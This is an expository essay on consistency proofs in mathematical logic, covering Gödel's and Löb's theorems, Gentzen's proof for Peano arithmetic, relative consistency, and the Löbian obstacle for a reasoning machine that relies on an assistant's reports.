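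If it was uncertain whether S could prove Con(W), learning that it does lowers the credence that each system is consistent. Suppose the chance of such a proof was one half if both systems are consistent. The credence for W then drops from 0.95 to 0.91, and the credence for S from 0.90 to 0.82. In the extreme case, S and W are the same system, such as ZFC. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC), so an outsider who learned of such a proof should conclude that ZFC is inconsistent.

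### Can many stronger systems raise confidence in PA?

Probabilistic reflection is the attempt to design a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In a 2013 discussion of it, one participant proposed that a reasoner with degrees of belief could gain confidence in a statement by counting the systems that prove it. The reasoner would gain confidence in PA by building stronger and stronger systems and proving PA consistent in each.

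The obvious way to build many systems that prove Con(PA) gives a reasoner no extra reason to trust PA. The reasoner starts with PA + Con(PA), adds the statement that this system is consistent, and repeats the step a thousand times. Every system in the series proves Con(PA), but each would also do so if PA were inconsistent, because it would then be inconsistent too and prove every statement. The reasoner was certain to get these proofs either way, so a credence of 0.95 in PA stays at 0.95. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared a similar procedure to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

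The proposal is right that a statement with a proof in PA becomes more credible if it also has a proof in a weaker system that is more likely to be sound. The number of systems that prove it doesn't matter. A theorem with proofs in Q, PA and ZFC is as secure as its proof in Q, so doubts about infinite sets give no reason to doubt the theorem.

Several proofs of Con(PA) could support PA more than one does if the systems did not extend PA and could go wrong independently of one another. If two such systems each have a credence of 0.90 and both prove Con(PA), PA can be inconsistent only if both of them are, which has a chance of 0.01. The credence for PA then rises from 0.95 to 0.9995, compared with 0.995 for a single system. Some systems do prove PA consistent without extending it, and the best known is Gerhard Gentzen's from the 1930s. But it is hard to believe that their faults would be independent,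 because they all contain basic arithmetic and the same people found their axioms plausible for related reasons. Suppose that 0.04 of the 0.05 credence in PA's inconsistency comes from a fault that every such system would share. Then no number of proofs can raise the credence for PA above about 0.96.

The participant who made this proposal had earlier asked why a reasoner who doubts PA should trust a system because PA proves it consistent. The replies distinguished between using a system and believing it reliable. One reply described a machine that always acts on the judgments of a certain box. Even if the box outputs the judgment that it is unreliable, the machine keeps using it, since it has no other judgments to act on, and may use it to choose a replacement. In the same way, a reasoner built to believe everything PA proves will accept W once PA proves Con(W), regardless of what it believes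 about PA. This explains why the reasoner accepts W, but doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept PA.

### What counts as evidence about the prover

A finding is evidence for S only if it would probably have turned out differently were S faulty. A proof of Con(W) does not meet this condition, but some other findings do, at least in part.

A system makes refutable predictions whenever it proves Π1 sentences. If S proves that a program runs forever and the program stops, S is inconsistent. O'Connor's *ZFC + Woodin Cardinals Consistent* reports that the set theorist Hugh Woodin, at a conference in Vienna, predicted that nobody would find an inconsistency in the next 10,000 years in ZFC with an axiom stating that there are infinitely many Woodin cardinals. He offered to resign his position if anyone did. Woodin cardinals are infinite sizes too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. O'Connor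 then proposed the claim on the Foresight Exchange, an online prediction market. In a seminar talk, Friedman (2014) described a more active test, a computer investigation based on Π1 sentences that would either produce an inconsistency in certain axioms about very large infinite sizes or "arguably" confirm that they are consistent.

The word "arguably" is appropriate because how much a search that finds nothing supports the consistency of S depends on how likely it was to find a contradiction if there was one. Suppose the credence that S is consistent is 0.90 before such a search. If the search had a 50% chance of finding a contradiction in an inconsistent S, the credence rises to about 0.947. If it had only a 1% chance, the credence rises to about 0.901. The shortest contradiction in an inconsistent system may be far too long for anyone to write down, and nobody has a good estimate of how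 likely that is.

Levy (2021), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, does not accept the failure to find a contradiction in a theory as grounds for believing it consistent. He compares consistency with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed the conjecture up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, but he holds that this does not justify believing it even for the next even number. He gives no more weight to the fact that many clever people have used a theory for years without finding a contradiction. He cites Joel David Hamkins's point that before Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, many clever people had tried and failed to refute its negation, which turned out to be inconsistent.

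The example shows that a long search can miss a contradiction, but a search that finds none can still be some evidence of consistency. Levy sets a standard for outright belief, and a credence can rise without meeting it. Mathematicians also trust proofs that a computer or another person has checked. Levy grants that this trust is inductive but sets it aside. Most outsiders have this kind of evidence that S proves Con(W), so anyone who rejected such evidence entirely could seldom begin the calculation above.

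Even an endless search for a contradiction in PA would not make some reasoners certain that PA is consistent. A participant in the 2013 discussion pointed this out for a reasoner that spreads its probability over all the structures satisfying PA's axioms. In some of these structures, an extra element beyond the ordinary numbers plays the part of a proof of 0 = 1. A search checks only the ordinary numbers, so it never rules these structures out. Suppose the reasoner gives 0.90 to PA's consistency, 0.06 to contradictions that a search would eventually reach, and 0.04 to structures with such an extra element. However long it searches, its credence that PA is consistent will not rise above 0.90/0.94, or about 0.957.

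Testing predictions and searching for contradictions cannot reveal that a consistent system is unsound. For example, PA + Con(PA) + ¬Con(PA + Con(PA)) is consistent, and all its Π1 theorems are true. It proves the false statement that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent, but it gives no bound on how long a search for the contradiction would take, so no failed search can refute it.

To detect a fault of this kind, we need to understand what the axioms of S are about. Chow explains that the standard way to show axioms consistent is to exhibit a structure that satisfies them, which for PA is the natural numbers. A contradiction in PA would mean that the natural numbers both have and lack some property, which is impossible. But having such a structure doesn't make a system sound, since by Gödel's completeness theorem every consistent system has one. For example, every structure that satisfies PA + Con(PA)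 + ¬Con(PA + Con(PA)) contains elements besides the ordinary numbers. To judge S sound, we have to find its arithmetical axioms true of the ordinary numbers. If S is a set theory, we need an interpretation of its sets on which its axioms are true and its numbers are the ordinary ones.

How much this establishes depends on how well we understand the interpretation. Chow thinks that anyone who finds the natural numbers and their properties clear, as most mathematicians do, should be satisfied that PA is consistent. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, was not satisfied, and pointed out in a 2010 lecture that some of these properties cannot be decided by calculation. Chow explains the worry that such a supposed property may be meaningless, in which case axioms about it would be neither true nor false.

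The interpretation of a stronger prover requires more assumptions. Third-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers, sets of numbers and sets of such sets, proves PA consistent. Levy thinks the reason to believe that third-order arithmetic is itself consistent is an intuition of arbitrary functions, in which the value for each argument is chosen independently. He argues that this intuition includes the axiom of choice and the view that the continuum hypothesis is definitely true or definitely false. Someone who doubts either of these should therefore also doubt, though not deny, that third-order arithmetic is consistent, and its proof of Con(PA) gives them no other reason to believe that it is. Levy's conclusion depends on his refusal to count inductive evidence. Someone who counts the many years without a known contradiction as evidence can reject the intuition and still have some reason to think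 third-order arithmetic consistent, but that evidence gives them no reason to think it sound.

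## When does a consistency proof give a doubter real grounds?

Third-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, but anyone who doubts PA probably doubts third-order arithmetic more. A consistency proof gives such a person grounds to trust PA only if they already accept everything the proof uses. David Hilbert built a research programme around this requirement in the 1920s.

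### Hilbert's programme

Hilbert interpreted points as pairs of real numbers and so showed that the axioms of geometry are consistent if the theory of the real numbers is. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, recounts that Hilbert wanted a direct proof that this theory is consistent, one that did not assume the consistency of another theory. He made finding such a proof the second of the 23 problems he posed in 1900.

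By 1921 the mathematicians L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl were rejecting much of the usual reasoning about infinite totalities, and Hilbert proposed to defend it on terms they could accept. Formalised reasoning about infinity is a finite string of signs, and he wanted to show that no such string is a proof of a contradiction. His argument would be "finitary", dealing only with objects one can survey completely, such as rows of strokes. Finitary reasoning can establish that 11 followed by 111 makes the same row as 111 followed by 11. It can also establish some Π1 sentences, and Hilbert hoped that consistency statements would be among them.

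Kripke (2021), in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program*, stresses that Hilbert had in mind a specific method of reinterpreting proofs. Zach gives the simplest case. Suppose a formal proof of 0 = 1 refers to an infinite totality only through one term e, which stands for a number with some checkable property A, if there is one. The axioms about e have the form "if t has A, then e has A", for particular numbers t. We first replace e with 0 throughout and check the resulting axioms by calculation. If one is false, its t has A and 0 does not, so we replace e with that t instead. Either way, all the axioms are now true, and the proof derives 0 = 1 from true numerical statements by elementary logic, which is impossible.

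When such terms are nested, correcting one can make another wrong, and it is no longer obvious that the corrections end. Hilbert's collaborator Wilhelm Ackermann believed he had a procedure for the general case, and in 1928 Hilbert announced that the consistency of number theory was settled. John von Neumann later found a counterexample to the procedure.

### What Gödel's second theorem rules out

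If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so neither does any system whose theorems PA also proves, such as primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). Similarly, if ZFC is consistent, PRA does not prove Con(ZFC), because ZFC proves everything PRA proves but does not prove its own consistency.

Hilbert never said exactly which methods are finitary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. W. Tait identifies them with those of PRA, Charles Parsons allows less, and Georg Kreisel allows as much as PA. On all three readings, Gödel's theorem rules out a finitary proof of Con(PA). In 1931, both Gödel and Hilbert's assistant Paul Bernays thought that some finitary methods might lie outside the formal systems of the time. But since about 1934, logicians have almost universally agreed that PA can formalise every method that Hilbert's school accepted as finitary before Gödel's results.

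Chow points out that a proof of Con(PA) needs at least one assumption that PA cannot prove, but may do without many of PA's own axioms. People often mistakenly conclude that any such proof must assume all of PA and more, which would make it useless to a doubter. Whether the proof helps a doubter depends on what the extra assumption is.

### Gentzen's proof

Gerhard Gentzen published a proof of this kind in 1936 and later reworked it. In outline:

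1. Assign to every proof in PA an ordinal, a generalised number that measures how complicated the proof is.
2. Give a procedure that would turn any proof of 0 = 1 into another proof of 0 = 1 with a smaller ordinal.
3. Show that a sequence of these ordinals cannot keep getting smaller for ever. Since a proof of 0 = 1 would produce such a sequence, there is no such proof.

These ordinals are finite expressions built from 0, addition and powers of a symbol ω, which counts as larger than every natural number. For example, ω + 3 is larger than ω, and ω·2 (short for ω + ω) is larger than ω + n for every n. Likewise, ω² is larger than every ω·n, and ω^ω is larger than every ω^n. The exponents can be expressions of the same kind, which gives ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each expression lists its powers with the largest first, and to compare two we look at the first place where they differ. The smallest ordinal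 larger than all these expressions is ε0, so logicians call them the ordinals below ε0.

Suppose we start at ω² and repeatedly choose a smaller ordinal. The first choice might be ω·7 + 4. We can then step down through ω·7 + 3 and so on to ω·7, and then perhaps to ω·6 + 1,000,000. Each time the multiple of ω drops, we can pick a finite remainder as large as we like, but the multiple can drop only seven times. The descent must therefore end, though we can't set a limit on the number of steps when we start at ω².

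For larger ordinals, we apply the same argument in layers. In a descending sequence, the exponent of the first power cannot increase. Exponents are less deeply nested expressions, so if we have already shown that descending sequences of those end, the first exponent must eventually stop changing. The number of times that power occurs then eventually stops changing too, and we can move on to the next, smaller power. The exponents we find this way form a descending sequence, so there are finitely many of them, and the original sequence must end.

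For step 2, suppose that a proof of 0 = 1 uses induction to show that every number has a property φ, and then applies this to the number 5. The induction combines a proof that 0 has φ with a proof that φ passes from each number to the next. We can replace it by starting from the proof for 0 and using the second proof five times. The new proof may be longer, but its ordinal is smaller, because Gentzen gives an induction a larger ordinal than any finite number of its steps, much as ω is larger than every natural number. Other reductions remove detours in which a proof establishes a general claim only to use a single case. A proof with nothing left to reduce would consist of elementary steps from true numerical statements, so it could not end in 0 = 1.

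### What the doubter must accept

PRA can formalise the whole proof except step 3, and Chow notes that step 3 is needed only for sequences that a simple kind of program generates. Gentzen's base theory is therefore PRA plus quantifier-free induction up to ε0. This induction principle states that if a checkable property holds of an ordinal below ε0 whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below ε0. The resulting theory proves Con(PA), so it is stronger than PA and, if PA is consistent, has a theorem that PA lacks. But it does not prove all of PA's induction axioms, so neither system extends the other.

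Gentzen's proof applies induction only to properties that a calculation can check. This matters to someone whose doubt about PA is that its induction axioms also apply to properties no calculation can decide, such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z...". Vladimir Voevodsky, for example, worried that such a property may be meaningless.

Gentzen's proof also doesn't assume that complicated sentences are true or false. Chow explains this with a game. To defend "for every x there is a y such that y is a prime larger than x", you let an opponent choose x and then choose y yourself, and you win if the resulting statement about numbers is true. For more complicated sentences, you may go back and change an earlier choice. Gentzen shows how to turn any proof in PA into a winning strategy for its conclusion, using the ordinals to show that the game always ends. There is no winning strategy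 for 0 = 1, so PA does not prove it. The doubter has to understand strategies and calculations, but doesn't have to ask whether the complicated sentence is true.

Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent helps a doubter who objects to induction on complex statements, but not one who objects to long inductions. *Five Conferences on Undecidability* (2007) repeats a French mathematician's joke that Gentzen proved induction up to ω consistent by using induction up to ε0. It replies with Kreisel's observation that PA's induction runs only up to ω but covers arbitrary statements, whereas Gentzen's runs much further but covers only statements without quantifiers ("for all" and "there is").

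PA can prove induction up to larger ordinals by using more complicated formulas. Given a property φ of ordinals, let φ′ hold of α when, for every β, if φ holds of everything below β, it also holds of everything below β + ω^α. Induction up to α for φ′ then yields induction up to ω^α for φ, but φ′ contains an extra quantifier. Starting from ordinary induction and adding quantifiers each time, PA can reach ω^ω, then ω^(ω^ω), and so on, up to any ordinal below ε0. No single proof in PA covers all of these ordinals, because that would require infinitely complicated formulas.

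The doubter therefore cannot justify the ordinals by these derivations in PA, which rely on the inductions they doubt, and needs to find the layered argument about descending sequences convincing in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gentzen called induction up to ε0 "indisputable", and Chow reports that he considered it more complicated than the argument that a descending sequence of natural numbers must end, but no different in character. A doubter who can follow the argument for ω² but loses confidence before ε0 can still accept a consistency proof for a part of PA with simpler inductions, because that proof needs only smaller ordinals.

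### Relative consistency

A relative consistency proof can also give a doubter grounds. In such a proof, a weak system such as PRA proves that if W is consistent, so is S. Anyone who accepts PRA and already believes that W is consistent should then believe that S is too. If PRA also proves the converse, W and S are equiconsistent.

Brouwer and his followers, the intuitionists, reject the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", as a general principle for statements about infinitely many cases. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic, which lacks this law. Chow notes that Gödel and Gentzen independently proved Heyting arithmetic consistent if and only if PA is. One direction is immediate, since every proof in Heyting arithmetic is also a proof in PA. For the other, they translated every sentence of PA as follows:

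- "A or B" becomes "not both not-A and not-B".
- "There is an x with A" becomes "not every x has not-A".
- Equations, "and", "not", "if" and "for every" stay as they are.

The law of excluded middle then becomes "not both not-A and not-not-A". Intuitionists accept this, because not-A and not-not-A contradict each other. An induction axiom becomes another induction axiom, and each rule of classical logic becomes something provable in intuitionistic logic. We can therefore convert any PA proof into a Heyting arithmetic proof of the translated conclusion. Since 0 = 1 is its own translation, a contradiction in PA would yield one in Heyting arithmetic. The conversion is simple enough for PRA to prove that it works.

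So an intuitionist who believes Heyting arithmetic is consistent has real grounds for believing PA is consistent, without accepting the law of excluded middle. For arithmetic, this gives Hilbert much of the defence he wanted against Brouwer. Kripke remarks that Hilbert had little interest in the arguments Brouwer accepted. Heyting arithmetic also goes well beyond finitary methods. It has an induction axiom for every formula, so the translation gives no grounds to someone who doubts induction.

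Gödel's result for the axiom of choice helps a different doubter, one who distrusts that axiom. According to the axiom, any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one element from each, even if nobody can give a rule for picking. Many mathematicians distrusted it, partly because it implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. ZF is ZFC without this axiom. Gödel defined within ZF a universe of "constructible" sets, built in stages, where each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from earlier stages. The definitions can be put in a fixed order, so picking the element with the earliest definition gives the rule that the axiom needs. One can then prove in ZF that all the axioms of ZFC hold if "set" means "constructible set".

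Any proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC would become a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF once we read it as a proof about constructible sets. So if ZF is consistent, ZFC is too. A mathematician who accepts ZF but finds the axiom of choice implausible can be sure that adding it introduces no contradiction, without believing that it holds for all sets.

In both examples, trust passes from one system to another with more theorems. PA proves that every program either stops or does not, which Heyting arithmetic does not prove, and ZFC proves theorems about infinite sets that ZF does not. As with the continuum hypothesis, the larger system, if consistent, cannot prove the smaller one consistent, because it would then prove its own consistency too. ZFC does prove PA consistent, so unless ZFC is inconsistent, nobody can prove in PRA that if PA is consistent, ZFC is too.

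Relative consistency alone justifies belief only in the new system's Π1 theorems, as the example of PA + ¬Con(PA) showed. Someone who accepts ZF but doubts the axiom of choice can believe all of ZFC's arithmetical theorems. ZF already proves them, because the constructible universe has the same natural numbers as the full universe.

A system can even prove new Π1 sentences without gaining consistency strength. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) gives the example of adding to PA a sentence called "slow consistency". This sentence states that for every n, if the computation of a certain very fast-growing function halts at n, then the part of PA with induction for formulas of up to n levels of quantifiers is consistent. The computation halts for every n, but PA cannot prove that it does. PA does not prove slow consistency, but it does prove that if PA is consistent, then so is PA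 with slow consistency as an axiom.

### Can PA prove itself consistent in another sense?

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that Gödel's theorem does not rule out Hilbert's original aim, because Con(PA) expresses more than Hilbert meant by consistency. The formula's "for every x" also covers the extra elements in non-standard structures, which code no actual proof. Artemov replaces the formula with a series of statements, one for each number n: "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". PA proves each of these by calculation. PA also proves that a certain program, given any n, outputs a proof in PA of the nth statement. Artemov counts the program together with this proof as a proof of PA's consistency inside PA.

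Gadsby takes no side on whether this is the right notion of consistency, but explains that a system S can give such a proof of W's consistency exactly when S proves "if S is consistent, so is W". When S and W are the same system, the conditional is trivial, so every system can prove its own consistency in this sense, including the inconsistent ones. Artemov describes a program that uses this fact. Given n, it checks whether n codes a contradiction. If not, it outputs the calculation, and if so, it uses the contradiction to prove the required statement.

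Artemov rejects that program as contrived and requires the formal proof to come from a genuine argument for consistency. In his own argument, he takes any proof in PA, finds how complex its formulas are, and uses a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. The axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1. His requirement is informal, and he compares it to another informal judgement, the usual one that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's substitute does not.

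The comparison is fair, but the argument cannot help someone who doubts PA's induction over complicated formulas. It uses truth definitions of unlimited complexity and reasons about them by induction, so it relies on the induction they doubt. Checking the finite proof that the program always works is not enough either. To believe its conclusion for all n, the doubter must trust that the Π1 sentences PA proves are true, which is equivalent to believing that PA is consistent.

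### Does Gentzen's proof add anything to belief in PA?

Mathematicians have disagreed about this since the 1930s. *From Boolean Valued Analysis to Quantum Set Theory* (2021) quotes Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians who wrote under one name. The group found induction up to ε0 less convincing than the methods Hilbert had asked for and called the certainty it provides "essentially a matter of personal psychology for each mathematician".

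Many mathematicians think they already had a better reason to believe PA is consistent, which is that the natural numbers satisfy its axioms. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) similarly holds that PA is justified if one accepts countable infinities. The argument doesn't require believing that infinite sets exist as abstract objects. Chow points out that the logician Solomon Feferman rejected that belief and still found the argument completely convincing. On this view, anyone who can follow Gentzen's reasoning about arbitrary finite expressions already understands the natural numbers, and so doesn't need his proof to trust PA.

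Chow observes that even asking whether PA is consistent requires the idea of arbitrarily long strings of symbols. But the argument from the numbers also assumes that formulas with any number of alternating quantifiers express meaningful properties. Someone can understand the sequence of natural numbers and still doubt this assumption, which Gentzen's proof does not use. For everyone else, as in the earlier credence calculation, the proof helps to the extent that the ordinals might be sound even if the argument from the numbers were not. A mathematician who is nearly certain of the natural numbers can gain little confidence from it.

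Voevodsky knew of Gentzen's proof but was not convinced. He objected that its claim about the ordinals rested only on self-evidence, and that by Gödel's theorem the usual induction techniques cannot establish that claim. Chow replies that Gentzen did argue for the claim, and that his argument is unremarkable by normal mathematical standards. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour used a far stronger induction to prove a celebrated theorem about networks, and nobody seems to have rejected their theorem for that reason. If Voevodsky wanted a proof in a system weaker than PA, Gödel's theorem rules one out, so the lack of such a proof is not a fault in Gentzen's.

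Chow also considers a more defensible objection, that we cannot in general compute when a descending sequence of ordinals will stop decreasing. Someone who rejects all uncomputable mathematics for this reason can work in the system RCA₀, which does not prove PA consistent. But RCA₀ also does not prove the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, a basic result of calculus which implies that every bounded infinite sequence of fractions has a subsequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together.

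Harvey Friedman turned this theorem into a relative consistency proof. He announced that if a weak base system plus the Bolzano–Weierstrass principle for fractions is consistent, then so is PA. The idea is to run all programs at once and build a sequence of fractions that changes whenever another program stops. The limit of the sequence encodes which programs ever stop, which no program can decide. Repeating the construction gives sets for more and more complicated formulas, and PA's induction axioms then follow from induction over sets. The proof is aimed at people who accept ordinary calculus but find PA's induction axioms, or the argument for the ordinals, artificially strong.

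Chow concludes that a doubter who rejects all these proofs must also reject significant parts of ordinary mathematics. This is a strong argument against someone who doubts PA but still uses calculus. It doesn't show that the doubt is mistaken, though, and some doubters are willing to reject that mathematics too. Edward Nelson did not even believe in PRA. Gentzen's proof needs PRA to verify that the reductions work, and the usual relative consistency proofs need it too, so none of them could give him grounds to believe their conclusions. He could agree that the proofs follow the rules without accepting their assumptions.

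Nelson was a formalist, meaning that he regarded mathematics as the manipulation of symbols by rules. Formalists can avoid asking whether the continuum hypothesis is true, but Chow argues that they cannot avoid asking whether PA is consistent, because a derivation of 0 = 1 would be a manipulation of symbols. He imagines a strict formalist who checks proofs but never takes a theorem to be about anything, even symbols. To this formalist, a proof of Con(PA) is just another string. Such a formalist also has no conclusive reason to think that a computer search for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b² would fail, and cannot explain why mathematicians predict the results of such searches so reliably. Chow suspects that few formalists, if any, are this strict. Nelson was not, since he thought that some systems could be shown to be consistent.

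A less extreme doubter may find talk of all possible proofs meaningless but still wonder whether PA has a contradiction short enough for anyone to write down. She needs to know only that no proof of 0 = 1 in PA has fewer than n symbols, for some very large but manageable n. PA proves every such claim, with proofs whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of n, but she does not trust PA. Pavel Pudlák and others conjecture that in a weaker system she does trust, the shortest proofs of these claims grow faster than any power of n. If they are right, any proof she could read and accept would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

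## Can a system show that its own conclusions are trustworthy?

A reasoner can verify the weaker system W in the stronger system S, and then S in another system, but the last system in the chain is always unverified. The regress would stop if a system could verify itself, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb showed exactly which statements of the form "if this system proves φ, then φ" such a system can prove.

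### Löb's theorem

Let S be a system that meets the three provability conditions, and write □φ for Prov_S(φ), "S proves φ". The theorem is:

If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence λ that amounts to "if I am provable, then φ". Gödel's method of self-reference supplies one for every φ, and S proves that λ is equivalent to □λ → φ. Suppose that S proves □φ → φ. Then S also proves each of these lines:

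1. λ → (□λ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(λ → (□λ → φ)), by condition 1: whatever S proves, it proves to be provable.
3. □λ → □(□λ → φ), by condition 2: if an "if–then" sentence and its first part are provable, so is its second part.
4. □λ → (□□λ → □φ), by condition 2 again.
5. □λ → □□λ, by condition 3: if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable.
6. □λ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
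7. □λ → φ, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. λ, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
9. □λ, from line 8 by condition 1.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines show, without using the supposition, that for any φ a proof of λ would lead to a proof of φ.

Curry's paradox uses the same argument with truth in place of provability. An example is the sentence "if this sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese". If the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese. That conditional is what the sentence claims, so the sentence is true, and the moon is made of cheese. With provability, the reasoning stops at line 6, which shows only that φ is provable. A system can complete the argument only if it can infer φ from "φ is provable".

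Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, notes that Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. Such sentences are always provable, because if H is equivalent to □H, then S proves □H → H, and so by Löb's theorem S proves H. Gödel's sentence, which asserts its own unprovability, has no proof in a consistent system.

### What a system can prove about its own theorems

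When φ is 0 = 1, the sentence □φ → φ is equivalent to Con(S), so by Löb's theorem S proves Con(S) only if it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent S therefore cannot prove even that it proves no contradiction, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's theorem covers every other φ as well. S proves "if S proves φ, then φ" only when it also proves φ, in which case the conditional follows trivially. A system can therefore show in advance that its proof of φ would be correct only when it already proves φ, which makes the assurance useless. The logician Raymond Smullyan called a reasoner with this property "modest".

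Nobody knows whether PA proves Goldbach's conjecture. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove the claim "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture itself. PA + Con(PA) proves this claim whether or not PA proves the conjecture, because the conjecture is a Π1 sentence.

The conditionals that a system cannot prove about itself may well be true. For example, "if PA proves 3 × 5 = 35, then 3 × 5 = 35" is true if PA is consistent, because a consistent PA doesn't prove 3 × 5 = 35. Adding the missing conditionals as axioms doesn't fix the problem. If PA is sound, we can safely add "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every φ, but the enlarged system cannot prove the corresponding conditionals about itself. If we instead let the new axioms refer to the enlarged system, Löb's theorem applies to each of them, so the system proves every sentence.

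Even if Löb's theorem allowed a system S to prove that all of S's theorems are true, the proof would be no evidence that they are, because an inconsistent S would prove the same thing. A stranger's assurance that he is honest is similarly weak evidence, because a liar would give it too.

### Hearing that your own system proves φ

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows why this matters in practice. A machine M reasons in S and is allowed to perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can prove that the assistant works correctly, so it can prove that A is provable in S (□A). But it cannot infer A from this without □A → A. M therefore has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already prove that the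 check will succeed.

M can run into the same problem on its own. It may have a short proof that A has a proof in S, while the proof of A itself would be too long for any machine to write down. Or its memory may record that it proved A yesterday but not contain the proof. Most of Weaver's cases come from a 2013 manuscript by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

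A parable from 2013 gives a reason for M's refusal, which might otherwise look pedantic. A young mathematician tells you a surprising theorem. She has not seen a proof, but she heard the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has established that he reasons exactly as she does and accepts only what he has proved. He heard it from his own advisor, whom he had checked in the same way. In this world history has no beginning, so the chain of advisors goes back forever. Each of them counts as having proved the theorem, since each has a valid argument from the previous advisor's proof, yet nobody has ever proved it directly.

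The advisors stand for fixed procedures that never question their results, so we can't assume that one of them would have noticed a false theorem, even in an infinite history. The problem also matters if real history is finite. Standard mathematics can describe infinite chains, so a rule of reasoning that fails on them can lead to a contradiction in a formal system.

We can see the contradiction by adding the mathematician's habit to S as a rule. Let T be S plus the rule "from 'T proves A', infer A", where proofs in T may use the rule itself.

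1. T can verify that it has this rule, so it proves "if T proves that T proves A, then T proves A".
2. This is the supposition of Löb's theorem, with "T proves A" in the place of φ. So T proves that T proves A.
3. By the rule, T proves A.

Because A can be any sentence, including 0 = 1, T is inconsistent. As in the parable, each conclusion rests only on the claim that someone has already proved it.

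The rule is harmless if it mentions S instead of T. If S is sound for Σ1 sentences and proves "S proves A", then A has a proof in S, so the rule yields no new theorems and only saves the work of checking. But if the assistant also uses the rule, its report shows only that S *with the rule* proves A, and M's rule does not apply to that.

M could accept more reports if each came with a number. M would act on A, on "S proves A", on "S proves that S proves A" and so on, for any stated number of repetitions. A machine that accepts A from a source labelled 1,584 must label its own report at least 1,585. The labels get smaller as we trace the report back, so after at most 1,585 steps we reach a source that proved A directly. If the report states only that *some* number of repetitions is enough, M still cannot act on it, and the parable suggests that it should not.

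### Weaver's notion of assertibility

Weaver notes that a machine with this policy still misses conclusions it ought to act on. It might prove "A, or S proves A" without being able to prove either part. It might also prove that S proves A(n) for each number n, without being able to prove "for every n, A(n)". Deleting all mention of provability doesn't solve the problem. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent". Deleting the references to proof turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which effectively denies PA's consistency.

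He therefore adds a new predicate, "is assertible", meant to apply to any sentence for which there is a perfect rational justification. Its axioms include the following:

- If A, then A is assertible. (Weaver calls this "capture".)
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.
- If A and "if A then B" are assertible, so is B.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for each n.

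One further axiom states that all the other axioms of the system are assertible. The enlarged system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. By capture, the further axiom is assertible too, so all the axioms are. The rule of inference preserves assertibility, so by induction every line of every proof is assertible.

The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Using the same reasoning as the program that Artemov rejects as contrived, it proves that for each number n it can prove "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this system". So each of these sentences is assertible, and by the last axiom on the list, so is the general statement that no number codes such a proof.

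Weaver then gives M the rule that whenever A licenses an action, "A is assertible" licenses it too. M can act on the assistant's report because A is assertible if the system proves it. The two harder cases also work because the axioms for "or" and "for every" turn the disjunction into "A is assertible" and the series of instances into "'for every n, A(n)' is assertible". The rule suits an assistant that only proves theorems, but Weaver finds it much harder to approve a successor that acts on its own judgement.

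None of this contradicts Löb's theorem, because the system cannot infer A from "A is assertible". Weaver leaves out that principle because accepting it would mean endorsing all proofs, including those that use the principle itself. He also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility. A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows why both are left out. If L holds, it is not assertible, but by capture it is, so the system proves not-L. If the system could also infer L from "L is assertible", it would conclude from not-L that L is not assertible. That is equivalent to L, so the system would contradict itself. With excluded middle, the system could argue that L is either assertible or not, and that 0 = 1 is assertible in either case.

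The value of the self-endorsement depends on the system Weaver starts from. He proves that if its axioms are true, the enlarged system never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that one is assertible. But suppose we start from PA + ¬Con(PA). The enlarged system is consistent if PA is, and it proves that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that 0 = 1 is one of its theorems, so it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since every sentence follows from 0 = 1, it proves that every sentence is assertible, and Weaver's rule would then let M perform any action. This unsound system proves the same endorsement of itself as a sound one does, so an outsider can't use the endorsement to tell them apart.

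### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

Weaver's licensing rule is a decision by M's designers about when M should act, and they need their own reasons for thinking it safe. A later proposal does not use the new predicate. It holds that an agent that acts on its own proofs already assumes that their conclusions are true of the world, although it has not proved this. Similarly, a chess program applies the rules it was given, though its code contains no statement that they are correct. The agent can extend the same assumption to someone else's proofs in the same logic. On this view, Löb's theorem is correct but creates no obstacle, since nobody can justify their whole way of reasoning from within.

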